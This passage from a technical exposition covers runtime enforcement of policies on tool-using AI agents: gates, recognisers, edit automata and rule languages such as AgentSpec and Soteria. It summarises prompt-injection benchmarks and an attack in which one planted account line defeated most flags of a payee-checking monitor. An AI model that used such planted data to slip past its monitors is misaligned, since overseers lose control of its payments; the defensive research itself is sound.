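Replacement can still reduce the loss a gate causes, provided each replacement keeps the sequence good, as cutting Ana's second transfer to 400 does. Ray calculates the reduction for a gate that relies on a fallible judge. If the gate stops a compliant action with probability α, and each such block counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per compliant action is α. If an acceptable replacement with a loss of at most ℓ always exists, the expected loss falls to at most ℓα. With α = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.3, it falls from 0.1 to at most 0.03. A gate whose oracle is always right never stops a compliant action, so it has no such loss to reduce.

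Ray treats a human reviewer as a form of replacement, provided that the gate consults the reviewer only where it would otherwise block and that the reviewer always returns an action that keeps the sequence good. He makes no claim about reviewers who get this wrong. A reviewer might see that the invoice is genuine and approve the second transfer of 600 to Ana without noticing that it exceeds the cap, and the gate would then be unsound.

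The gate can prevent this by testing the reviewer's choice in the same way as the agent's proposals, but then the reviewer can't override the cap. A company that wants overrides can write them into the policy, for example as "no total above 1,000 without an earlier recorded approval". This is also a safety property, because the first unapproved transfer above the cap completes a bad prefix. A gate can therefore enforce it as long as approvals appear in the trace. Reviewers of this kind can't make the confirmation rule enforceable, because no action ever makes a prefix bad for that rule, so the gate never has a blocked action to refer to them.

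### When the agent can't propose everything

Soundness applies to any sequence of actions the agent proposes, including an endless series of payments. If the surrounding software rules out some sequences, a gate may be able to enforce more policies. Bauer and colleagues consider programs in which every run ends with a special stop action that appears nowhere else. On such systems, their insertion automata can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, because the monitor can detect the end of a run from the stop action.

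A gate with replacement can use the same idea to enforce the confirmation rule. It allows every action until the agent proposes to stop. If a payment is still unconfirmed, the gate replaces the stop action with a confirmation, which covers all earlier payments. Otherwise it lets the agent stop. Compliant runs go through unchanged and every run ends with its payments confirmed, so the gate is sound and transparent for a policy that isn't a safety property.

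The guarantee now depends on the software that supplies the stop action. An agent stuck in a loop of payments would never produce a stop action, so Bauer and colleagues suggest a timeout that counts as one. The gate must also be able to confirm the payment itself. It can if confirming means calling a tool in the company's own system, but not if the supplier has to confirm.

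## Deciding whether a sequence is still acceptable: memory and computation

The gate theorem covers only safety properties for which an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix. For the daily cap and the revocation rule, the algorithm needs a few stored facts and one comparison per action. For some other safety properties, no algorithm can decide in time, however much memory it has, even though every violation is eventually detected.

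### Violations that come to light too late

Suppose an agent can only wait or call submit(M), which sends a program M to a computing service. The policy allows the agent to wait forever. It also allows the agent to call submit(M) and then wait forever, provided that M never halts.

This policy is a safety property. If M eventually halts, no continuation of submit(M) obeys the policy, so submit(M) is already a bad prefix. After the submission, any action other than waiting also completes a bad prefix.

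A monitor can eventually detect every violation by running a copy of M, one step each time the agent waits. If M halts after a million steps, the monitor reports the violation at the millionth wait. If M never halts, the monitor never reports a violation, but the absence of a report at any point doesn't establish that the trace is acceptable.

A gate must decide whether to allow submit(M) when the agent proposes it. If the gate were sound and transparent, it would allow the submission exactly when M never halts, so anyone could find out whether a program halts by checking whether the gate allows its submission. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no gate can enforce the policy.

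Computer scientists call a set co-recursively enumerable if some procedure eventually identifies everything outside it, though it may run forever on things inside the set. The good prefixes of the submission policy form such a set. Schneider's three conditions from 2000 include nothing about computation, and Mahesh Viswanathan added a requirement of this kind in a doctoral thesis the same year. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider argued in 2006 that the requirement is necessary but too weak, because a monitor must also be able to step in before the violation. Ray presents his condition as a refinement of their classification for monitors that can't end the run. It requires a yes or no answer for every prefix in finite time.

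Late detection may be enough if the service can cancel the job at the millionth wait and reverse its effects, but not if the submission did something that nobody can undo.

Coding agents raise a similar problem whenever they run a script, because the script is an argument of the tool call and the gate must judge it before it runs. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language for agents whose uses include checking such scripts. One rule flags a Python program if it requests a web address outside an approved list and also writes output. These checks look for patterns in the source code and don't predict what the program will do, so they always give an answer, but some of their answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Across all categories, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them.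 On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of those 333 harmless and let them run, including all 24 that the rules had flagged for unsafe deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects).

A stricter policy also helps, as it did for the confirmation rule. The gate could allow submit(M) only if a checker proves within a minute that M never halts, but it would then block some programs that never halt.

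No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary script will ever email an outsider. But if the script's emails pass through the gate, the gate can check each one when the script tries to send it. Being able to check a script's actions as it runs is one advantage of placing a gate at the system calls, as *AgentBouncer* does.

### What a gate has to remember

A gate needs a recogniser, an automaton that reads actions one at a time and keeps just enough information to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, so the gate doesn't need to store the whole sequence of past actions. The gate blocks any action that would put the recogniser in a bad state, and the recogniser's state changes only when the gate allows an action.

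Some rules can be checked with a fixed number of states. The revocation rule needs one bit, and "confirmation within five further actions" needs a counter that never exceeds five.

In 2004 Philip Fong studied monitors that remember only the set of actions that have occurred, without their order or number. He called this memory a shallow history. It is enough for the revocation rule, because it shows whether a revocation has happened, but it isn't enough for the daily cap. After one transfer of 400 to Ana, the assistant may make another, but after two it may not make a third, and in both cases the set contains only transfer(Ana, 400). A shallow history is also too little for some rules about order. If a payment needs an approval that is more recent than the last edit to the invoice, then "edit, approve" permits the payment and "approve, edit" doesn't, although both leave the same set.

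A monitor could instead keep the last k actions, with their order and number. That works for the five-action rule but not for revocation, because the monitor loses its record of the revocation once the assistant has read k more documents.

No fixed number of states is enough when a rule depends on data from an unlimited range. For example, if only the person who has authenticated may see an account, a recogniser with a separate state for each possible person would need infinitely many states. Register automata, which Kaminski and Francez introduced in 1994, solve this by adding a fixed number of registers to the states. Each register holds one piece of data, which the automaton can compare with the data in the current action. In Ray's recogniser for this rule, authenticate(p) stores p in a register, and an access by q leads to the bad state unless q equals the stored p.

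A register can hold only one person, so a fixed set of registers can't keep track of everyone if any number of people can be authenticated at once. Registers also can't add up amounts. Ray's recognisers therefore also have a table of counters with one entry for each key, such as a recipient. Every entry starts at 0, and only finitely many are nonzero at any moment.

### The daily cap step by step

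The key for the daily cap is a recipient paired with a day. Suppose the assistant proposes four transfers to Ana in one day, under a cap of 1,000.

| Proposed transfer | Stored total | Total if allowed | Decision | New stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 600 | allow | 600 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 | allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | block | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | allow | 1,000 |

If the gate added the blocked 200 to the total, it would also block the 100, even though transfers of 600, 300 and 100 together stay within the cap. Ben's entry for the same day stays at 0.

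Amounts are never negative, so once the total n goes above 1,000 it stays there, and its exact value no longer matters. Ray therefore stores min(n, 1001) instead of n. A gate that blocks every transfer over the cap uses only the values from 0 to 1,000. The value 1,001 is useful when someone runs the recogniser over a finished log, or when exceeding the limit has some other consequence, such as requiring approval for emails to anyone who has received more than 1,000 that day. With this value included, the counter has 1,002 possible values and fits in ten bits.

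This shortcut fails if totals can decrease. Suppose refunds reduce the total in the email rule. The counter holds 1,001 whether the true total is 1,200 or 1,500, but a refund of 300 would bring only the 1,200 back under the limit. If a counter is only meant to grow, the gate must also reject negative amounts. Otherwise transfer(Ana, −500) would lower Ana's total and allow more payments.

The date must come from a trusted clock because an agent that supplied it could put tomorrow's date on a transfer, and the gate would start a new counter at 0. Ray assumes an adapter that attaches the clock's date to each call before the recogniser reads it. The recogniser applies the cap to whatever dates it receives, in any order, so it can't correct wrong dates from a faulty clock.

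With fixed days, the assistant can also send Ana 1,000 just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A cap on every 24-hour period would prevent this, but the gate would then have to drop each transfer from the total after a day. A counter that only grows can't do that, so the gate would have to store the time and amount of each recent transfer.

The table gains an entry for every new combination of recipient and day, so memory grows with use. The time per decision grows much more slowly. In Ray's analysis, it grows with the logarithm of the number of stored keys, because the gate can look up an entry in a sorted structure. A company can delete entries for past days to free memory, as long as the clock never goes back.

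### Enforcing a policy that nobody can analyse

Before switching on a policy, its author may want to know whether it can ever block anything. A policy that can't probably contains a mistake, such as a misspelled tool name in a rule. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every policy if recognisers may have two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are very simple computers.

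1. A Minsky machine has two counters, both starting at 0, and a finite list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and names the next instruction. Another tests whether a counter is 0. If it is, the machine jumps to one instruction, and if it isn't, the machine subtracts 1 and jumps to another. There is also an instruction to halt. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.
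2. Take any Minsky machine and build a recogniser for an agent with two actions, tick and safe. Each tick carries out the machine's next instruction. The action safe moves the recogniser to a state that permits everything from then on. The halt instruction is the bad state.
3. After n ticks, the recogniser's state and counters are the same as the machine's after n steps. A bad prefix therefore exists exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell whether such a policy ever blocks anything could also tell whether any Minsky machine halts, which is impossible.

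A gate can still enforce all of these policies. It runs one instruction of the program for each proposed tick and blocks the tick that would reach the halt instruction. Each decision covers only one step of the program, whereas the submission policy requires the gate to determine in a single decision whether the program halts.

Ray also describes a class of policies that an algorithm can analyse. Their counters only grow, and each test compares one counter, possibly with the current amount added, to a fixed number. Each key has its own counters, which only actions naming that key can read or change. A policy may also have registers and a fixed list of overall totals, but these parts can't refer to one another. Deciding whether a policy in this class can ever block anything is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can do it with memory at most polynomial in the policy's length, though it may take exponential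 time. The class includes the daily cap (with dates from a trusted clock), the revocation rule and the authentication rule.

The proof reduces an infinite search to a finite one in several ways.

- *Counters.* A counter that only grows needs no values beyond its largest limit plus one.
- *Keys.* One recipient is enough. If transfers to Ana and Ben are mixed together and Ana's total exceeds the cap, then Ana's transfers alone also exceed it. The algorithm therefore searches for a violation with a single recipient, even though the assistant may pay any number of people.
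- *Registers.* The recogniser only tests whether pieces of data are equal. The algorithm can therefore keep track of which registers hold equal values and ignore the values themselves.
- *Separate parts.* Because the parts can't refer to one another, any violation is a violation of one part, and the algorithm can search each part by itself.

The finite search may still be very large. A cap of a billion takes only thirty bits to write down, but it gives the counter about a billion possible values. The algorithm avoids storing them all by guessing each next action and keeping only the current state and the number of steps so far. By a standard theorem, the guessing can be eliminated while the memory stays polynomial.

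The restriction on comparing counters excludes some ordinary business rules, such as "refunds never outnumber payments", which compares two growing counts. If such comparisons were allowed, two growing counters could imitate one that goes up and down. One would count the increases and the other the decreases, and the two would be equal exactly when the imitated counter is 0. With two such pairs, a recogniser could imitate a Minsky machine, and the analysis would be impossible again.

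Ray's proofs are ordinary written proofs. He also supplies a program that compares the finite version with direct calculation for caps up to three and traces of up to five actions. He describes the program as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

### The rule languages of agent gates

A rule in AgentSpec has three main parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. For example, a rule triggered by a transfer checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The language can negate conditions and require several at once, but it has no expressions for "earlier" or "at most three times". Wang and colleagues define each condition as a function of the current state and the proposed action. A programmer writes these functions in ordinary code, or a language model generates them.

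What AgentSpec can enforce therefore depends mostly on that code. A programmer could write a function, exceeds_daily_cap, that adds up Ana's transfers, and a rule could use it to enforce the cap. But the rule would contain only the function's name, so a tool that checks whether the rule can ever block anything would have to analyse the function, and no algorithm can do that for arbitrary code. Ray classes AgentSpec as the kind of gate described in his theorem, on the assumption that AgentSpec's conditions have exact answers.

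Progent is a system that restricts what an agent may do with its tools. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes its language as one of conditions on the current call. The recogniser needs no memory to check such conditions. Ray places Progent's common rules within the class that an algorithm can analyse, and Agent-C among gates that may also replace actions. Agent-C checks constraints on the order of calls with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. It can also restrict which data flows from one call to another.

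*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language that can refer directly to past calls. Each rule is a logical formula about the whole trace. One airline rule allows a reservation to be cancelled only if an earlier check on that reservation found that none of its flights had been flown. Another requires a refund amount to derive from the result of looking up the reservation. The monitor stores every completed call with its arguments and result. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to this record and evaluates the formulas that the call could violate.

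The cancellation rule would need only one bit per reservation, which the recogniser sets when the check succeeds. Storing every call takes more memory but lets the same monitor evaluate any formula in the language. The extra memory is small for short tasks, and He and colleagues limited theirs to 100 steps.

Evaluating a formula on the trace so far doesn't always show whether the trace is a good prefix. One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Like the confirmation rule just after a payment, this formula is false just after the write, but the agent can still make it true by reading the file. For this reason, He and colleagues evaluate such rules only when the task ends.

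Checking each rule separately can miss a bad prefix that arises from two rules together, as "pay, revoke" did from the revocation and confirmation rules. For example, an agent might write a file that another rule forbids it to read. Soteria reduces this risk by having the model first draw up a plan, which a theorem prover checks against all the rules. The agent can normally depart from the plan, but a strict mode allows only the planned steps.

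Some of Soteria's rules also depend on the result of the call being checked, which doesn't exist until the call has run. The monitor re-evaluates those rules afterwards, so it can detect a violation of them but not prevent it.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and found no violations. They measured violations with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so the result shows that the monitor applies the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas express the original policies correctly. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. They also translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, and agents with AgentSpec committed 7 to 21 violations on the 50 airline tasks, depending on the model. The difference between Soteria and AgentSpec reflects the quality of the translation as well as the two languages.

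### What the trace has to record

A recogniser can only use events that appear in its input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested how much this matters by running formal monitors over recorded agent runs. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. The others included 483 attacks from STAC, in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. The researchers wrote the rules in a logic that can refer to data, earlier events and how long ago those events happened. They used an existing monitor, MonPoly, for the STAC runs, and two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same attacks.

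The researchers began with five general rules. Each requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring equipment. The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

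These rules did little more than recognise risky types of action. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o contained an explicit approval, so the condition "without an earlier approval" was always true. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. The results also depended on how tools were assigned to types. Across four different assignments, the rules flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of benign runs.

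Results improved when a rule could use information that the traces did contain. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A recogniser for this rule needs one bit per payee. The table compares these two rules with a third, which counts a payee as known only if one of the agent's own lookups returned the name.

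| Rule for bank transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Flags removed by one planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approval required | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Payee must appear in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Payee must come from the agent's own lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The percentages for benign runs come from only 25 runs. But across 700 benign banking runs with various models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

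The last column shows the results of an attack on the monitor. The researchers added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine account entry. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. A similar line defeated 99% of the flags under a rule about email recipients. Requiring the name to come from the agent's own lookup stopped this attack completely and did not change the other two columns. An attacker who controlled the account service could still bypass the rule. The two payee rules gave different results only when the line was planted, so telling them apart requires a test that attacks the monitor.

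None of the attack benchmarks recorded real times, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. One rule required the user's consent within the 24 hours before a data export. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but it doesn't show how often agents would break it.

Approvals were missing from AgentDojo because the user speaks only once, at the start, before the agent has proposed any action. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks contained an approval before the harmful step. The researchers also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything, and found the user's permission before the change in 52.5% of them. They recommend that future benchmarks give the user a turn after the agent proposes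 an action and record twelve facts about each event, including the time, any approval, and whether the source is trusted.

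## Edit automata: what holding actions back adds

Edit automata can enforce the confirmation rule, which no gate can enforce, because they can hold each payment until its confirmation arrives. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory of these monitors from finite to infinite runs so they could compare what edit automata enforce with safety and liveness properties.

### One step of an edit automaton

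An edit automaton has a set of states Q, which may be infinite, a starting state, and a computable transition function

δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

where A is the set of actions and · stands for no action. The function takes the current state and the action that the agent is proposing. It returns a new state and either an action or ·.

- If it returns an action, the automaton carries that action out. The agent's proposal stays in place, and the automaton reads it again at the next step. This is an insertion.
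- If it returns ·, the automaton removes the proposal without carrying it out. This is a suppression.

An edit automaton produces its other responses by combining insertion and suppression. To allow a payment, the automaton inserts the same payment and then suppresses the proposal. To halt the agent, it suppresses everything from then on. To delay a payment, it suppresses the proposal, records the payment in its state, and inserts it later. Unlike a gate, it can also carry out several actions in response to one proposal.

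These extra powers add nothing if the automaton must carry out each action of a compliant trace before it reads the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2003 that edit automata under this restriction enforce only safety properties if the program can attempt any sequence of actions. The 2005 theory therefore drops the restriction. It calls an edit automaton transparent if, when the proposed trace obeys the policy, the automaton eventually carries out the same actions in the same order. Soundness is unchanged, and a run that stops counts as complete.

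### Holding a payment until its confirmation

While the automaton holds an action back, the agent has to carry on as if the action had succeeded. Ligatti and colleagues call this feigning acceptance. Databases use a similar method for transactions, which are groups of changes that must either all take effect or all be discarded. A database writes the changes to an intentions file and applies them only when the transaction is complete.

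Suppose an assistant can read documents, make payments and confirm them, and one confirmation covers all earlier payments. The table shows an edit automaton enforcing the confirmation rule.

| Proposed | In the store afterwards | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| read | nothing | read |
| pay Ana | pay Ana | nothing |
| read | pay Ana, read | nothing |
| pay Ben | pay Ana, read, pay Ben | nothing |
| confirm | nothing | pay Ana, read, pay Ben, confirm |
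| read | nothing | read |

When the assistant proposes the confirmation, the automaton inserts four actions and then suppresses the proposal. By the end, it has carried out exactly what the assistant proposed, in the same order.

If the assistant never confirms, the store only grows.

| Proposed | In the store afterwards | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| read | nothing | read |
| pay Ana | pay Ana | nothing |
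| read | pay Ana, read | nothing |
| read | pay Ana, read, read | nothing |
| read, and so on for ever | pay Ana and every later read | nothing |

The automaton has carried out a single read, which obeys the rule because it contains no payment.

The reads have to wait behind the payment because the output must be identical to the proposals. In Ray's account of the same rule, the automaton stores only the payments. That is enough for his counterexample, in which only idle steps follow the payment. But if the automaton let the reads through at once, it would turn "pay Ana, read, confirm" into "read, pay Ana, confirm".

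Edit automata can also enforce everything that gates can, by suppressing each action that would complete a bad prefix. No gate can enforce the confirmation rule, so Ray concludes that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata.

### Renewal properties

A policy P is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace x,

x ∈ P if and only if infinitely many prefixes of x are in P.

Equivalently, x is in P exactly when every prefix of x extends to a longer prefix of x that is in P.

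The confirmation rule is a renewal property because an infinite trace obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Suppose an infinite trace obeys the rule. If it contains infinitely many payments, it also contains infinitely many confirmations, and each prefix that ends in a confirmation obeys the rule. If it contains only finitely many payments, every prefix long enough to include the last payment's confirmation obeys the rule. Conversely, suppose infinitely many prefixes obey the rule. For any payment in the trace, one of these prefixes extends beyond it and so contains a later confirmation, which means the whole trace obeys the rule.

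The definition also covers finite traces, so Ray's version of the rule becomes a renewal property only after we add the finite traces in which every payment is later confirmed.

Ligatti and colleagues call a policy reasonable if it contains the empty trace and an algorithm can decide whether it contains any given finite trace. They prove that an edit automaton can enforce every reasonable renewal property, with output identical to the input whenever the input complies. Their construction follows the method in the tables. Let v be the sequence of actions carried out so far and s the sequence in the store. When the agent proposes an action a, the automaton does one of two things.

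1. If vsa is in P, it carries out the actions in s, then a, and empties the store.
2. Otherwise, it adds a to the end of s.

After each proposal, v is therefore the longest prefix of the proposed trace that is in P. At the start, v is the empty trace, which is in P by assumption. The automaton is sound and transparent in every case:

- If the agent stops after a trace in P, the last test succeeded and the automaton has carried out everything.
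- If the agent stops after a trace outside P, the automaton has carried out a shorter trace that is in P.
- If the agent proposes an infinite trace in P, infinitely many prefixes pass the test. The automaton empties the store infinitely often, so every action comes out eventually.
- If the agent proposes an infinite trace outside P, only finitely many prefixes pass. The automaton carries out the longest of them and nothing more.

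An edit automaton of this kind checks whether the trace is acceptable now, whereas a gate checks whether it can still become acceptable, which is always true for the confirmation rule. The automaton can use the stricter test because failing it only delays the action.

Edit automata can also enforce a few policies that aren't renewal properties. Suppose a policy contains only the empty trace and the infinite trace

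start, tick, tick, tick, …

The infinite trace has just one prefix in the policy, the empty one, so this isn't a renewal property. But once the agent proposes "start", only one acceptable trace remains, so the automaton can carry out "start" and then insert ticks for ever without reading another proposal. The output always obeys the policy, and it matches the agent's proposals if the agent was going to tick for ever anyway.

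The exact theorem makes an exception for an infinite trace of this kind if some prefix of it has only one acceptable continuation and the automaton can compute that continuation from the prefix. Ligatti and colleagues think the exception adds relatively little. It applies only when the monitor no longer needs the agent's proposals.

### How renewal relates to safety and liveness

Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite trace obeys a safety property, so do all of its infinitely many prefixes. If it violates the property, it has a bad prefix, and only the finitely many shorter prefixes can obey the property.

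Some liveness properties are renewal properties and others aren't. The table gives an example of each possible combination.

| Policy | Safety | Liveness | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace is allowed | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily cap on transfers | yes | no | yes |
| Confirmation some time after payment | no | yes | yes |
| Obtain credentials, then log in, repeatedly, but never as root | no | no | yes |
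| The program runs for ever | no | yes | no |
| The program stops eventually and never opens a private file | no | no | no |

The last three examples come from Ligatti and colleagues. In the login policy, a user may obtain credentials any number of times before logging in, and may then start again. A trace that ends after the user has obtained credentials violates the policy, but a login would complete it, so the policy isn't a safety property. It isn't a liveness property either, because no later action can make a trace acceptable once the user has logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine. Ligatti and colleagues treat this as a transactional policy, which accepts traces that are a series of complete transactions. All such policies are renewal properties.

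An edit automaton also cannot enforce the requirement that a program eventually stop, for a different reason. Every finite trace satisfies this requirement, so the automaton has to carry out each action at once in case the program stops there. If the program never stops, the automaton carries out the whole endless trace, which violates the requirement.

The definition of renewal restricts only infinite traces, so every policy is a renewal property if all runs are finite. In that case, edit automata can enforce every reasonable policy, as Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2003.

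### When each payment needs its own confirmation

Suppose the company now numbers its payments and requires a separate confirmation for each, so that every "pay n" has a "confirm n" somewhere after it. An agent might always start the next payment before confirming the previous one:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Each payment is confirmed within three actions, so the infinite trace obeys the rule. But after each action at least one payment is still unconfirmed, so the only prefix that obeys the rule is the empty one. The rule is therefore not a renewal property.

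This is another form of an example from Ligatti and colleagues, in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens. They show that two resources are enough to cause the problem, if the program can open each of them repeatedly:

open 1, open 2, close 1, open 1, close 2, open 2, …

The problem disappears with a single resource, because closing it always leaves nothing open. Likewise, a company could avoid the problem by allowing only one unconfirmed payment at a time.

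No other edit automaton can enforce the numbered rule with identical output. Suppose one did, and let an agent propose the interleaved payments.

1. After any number of proposals, what the automaton has carried out must be a prefix of this trace. The trace obeys the rule, so the automaton must eventually reproduce it, and it can't take back an action.
2. The agent might stop at that point. What the automaton has carried out must then obey the rule, and the only such prefix is the empty one.
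3. The automaton has therefore carried out nothing after any number of proposals. It never carries out a single action of a trace that obeys the rule.

The exception for a unique continuation doesn't help, because at every point there are many ways to continue acceptably.

In a finite run, the automaton releases the payments if the agent eventually confirms them all, but the delay can be long. If an agent makes 1,000 payments in this pattern, the automaton holds payment 1 until the agent confirms payment 1,000. The definition of transparency does not limit this delay.

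### Releasing payments in a different order

The numbered rule becomes enforceable if the company lets independent payments leave in any order. The automaton can then store each payment separately and release it with its own confirmation.

| Proposed | Released if output must be identical | Released if payments may be reordered |
|---|---|---|
| pay 1 | nothing | nothing |
| pay 2 | nothing | nothing |
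| confirm 1 | nothing | pay 1, confirm 1 |
| pay 3 | nothing | nothing |
| confirm 2 | nothing | pay 2, confirm 2 |

Two traces count as equivalent here if they contain the same actions the same number of times, and the actions for each payment number come in the same order. If a trace obeys the rule, the automaton eventually releases every payment with its confirmation, so the output is equivalent to the input. If a trace violates the rule, the automaton holds the unconfirmed payments for ever and releases the others.

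The theory requires that no policy accept a trace and reject an equivalent one. If the agent proposes "pay 1, pay 2, confirm 2, confirm 1", this automaton carries out payment 2 before payment 1. A company that also requires payments to leave in numerical order therefore can't treat the proposed and executed traces as equivalent. Letting reads and emails go ahead of a stored payment also changes the order of actions, so those changes must be checked against this condition too.

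Ligatti and colleagues list two further ways different traces can be equivalent. One trace may leave out an unnecessary action, such as closing a file that is already closed, or it may replace actions with others that have the same effect. An automaton can sometimes avoid delay by inserting unnecessary actions. In one of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car may show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. A monitor can therefore insert a "show ticket" action just before each boarding, without waiting to see whether the passenger shows one later.

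A payments monitor could do something similar if it can issue confirmations itself and an extra confirmation is harmless. For each proposed payment, it would insert the payment and a confirmation, then suppress the proposal. It would not hold any payments back, but the confirmation would no longer show that anyone had checked the payment.

So what an edit automaton can enforce depends heavily on which traces count as equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues found no simple description of the policies enforceable under equivalence in general. Their theorem for that case describes the automaton as a function from input to output and largely restates the definition of enforcement. They regard the result for identical output as more informative, because any policy enforceable with identical output is also enforceable with equivalent output.

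### What should happen to a trace that breaks the policy

Transparency applies only to traces that obey the policy. For any other trace, soundness requires only that the automaton's output obey the policy, so the automaton can carry out actions unrelated to those the agent proposed.

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, worked through an example by Ligatti and colleagues in which a shopper must pay for any apples taken, either before or after taking them. Ligatti and colleagues had drawn an automaton for this policy that issues a warning and cancels the transaction if the shopper takes apples and doesn't pay immediately. Bielova and Massacci tried to obtain this automaton from the general theorem in Ligatti and colleagues' paper, but the theorem's construction gave a different one.

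| Proposed | Automaton drawn for the example | Automaton from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| pay 1, take 1 | take 1, pay 1 | pay 1, take 1 |
| take 1, pay 2, take 2 | warn | nothing |
| take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, take 2, pay 2 | nothing |
| pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | browse, warn | nothing |

The two automata agree on the proper purchase, except in the order of actions that the example treats as equivalent. They differ on all three violations, and neither quite matches the written description. When a shopper takes one apple without paying, browses, and then buys two apples properly, Bielova and Massacci would expect a warning followed by the browsing and the purchase. The drawn automaton drops the browsing. The automaton from the theorem also drops the purchase, because it never releases anything after an uncorrected violation.

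The same thing happens with the daily cap. Once the assistant proposes a second transfer of 600 to Ana, the automaton from the theorem holds that transfer and every later action forever. For safety properties, it produces the same output as a halting monitor. Another edit automaton could suppress only the second transfer, as a gate would. Both automata are sound and transparent, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

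Bielova and Massacci respond by classifying edit automata by how their output relates to their input. A late automaton always outputs some prefix of what the program proposed. An all-or-nothing automaton is a late automaton that, at each proposal, either releases its whole store or suppresses the new action. The theorem's construction gives an all-or-nothing automaton that always outputs the longest valid prefix. The automaton drawn for the market isn't late, because it inserts warnings the shopper never proposed. The classification distinguishes these automata, but it doesn't determine which response to a violation is best.

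Another solution is to include the monitor's response in the definition of enforcement. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010), in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, require a monitor to leave a valid trace unchanged and to cut any other trace to its longest valid prefix. They call a policy enforceable if every invalid infinite trace has only finitely many valid prefixes, since otherwise there is no longest one. They prove that the enforceable policies are exactly the response properties, under which an infinite trace is valid when infinitely many of its prefixes belong to some fixed set of finite traces.

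One of their examples of an unenforceable policy requires that only one kind of action occurs from some point on. For an assistant, this could be "from some point on, only read", where a finite trace is valid if it ends with a read. In the endless trace "read, write, read, write, …", every prefix that ends with a read is valid, so the monitor would release the actions it holds at each read and carry out the whole trace, which is invalid because the writes never stop.

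Their criterion restricts only invalid infinite traces, whereas renewal also restricts valid ones. The policy on opening and closing two resources meets their criterion, because if a program leaves a resource open forever, no later prefix is valid. But consider an endless trace in which the program always has at least one resource open and eventually closes each one. The trace is valid, yet a monitor that releases only valid prefixes would release nothing.

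### Monitors that only suppress

A monitor may need much less power if the policy is a safety property. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) describe monitors that can suppress, insert or replace actions, then study what suppression can do alone. In their main example, a server should answer each request before it accepts another, but a faulty version sometimes accepts a second request first. After letting a request through, one of their monitors suppresses any more until the server has sent an answer. It stores no requests for later, so suppressing a request is like blocking it at a gate.

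Aceto and colleagues write policies as formulas in a logic that describes the actions a system can take and how its behaviour can branch. They give a procedure that turns any formula in the logic's safety fragment into a suppression monitor, and prove that the resulting monitors are correct. A programmer therefore doesn't have to write the monitor by hand and prove that it matches the policy.

Writing monitors by hand is risky in their framework, because a monitor that has no instruction for an action lets it through and never intervenes again. One example monitor has instructions for requests and answers but not for the message that closes the server, which is harmless because the server stops after that message. But in a payments assistant, the first call to a newly added tool could switch off the daily cap for the rest of the run.

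Suppression alone can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties if it removes only unnecessary actions. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a policy requires an authenticated login on a system where an ordinary login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone. The monitor suppresses the ordinary login. If an authenticated login follows, the user has lost nothing, and if none follows, the monitor hasn't let through anything that violates the policy. This doesn't work for the confirmation rule because payments are necessary, so a monitor that suppresses one must be able to insert it later.

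## Irreversible, undelayable and unpreventable actions

An edit automaton that enforces the confirmation rule only delays payments and never takes one back. Ray nevertheless says that a gate can't do the same because of irreversibility. He writes that storing an action "presumes actions can be delayed and re-emitted; irreversibility removes exactly that power".

This explanation doesn't fit his own example. A bank transfer that nobody can recall after it has gone out can still wait an hour before it goes out. The transfer becomes final when the money leaves, and the store does all its work before then. It helps to separate three properties of an action:

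- It is reversible if someone can undo its effect afterwards.
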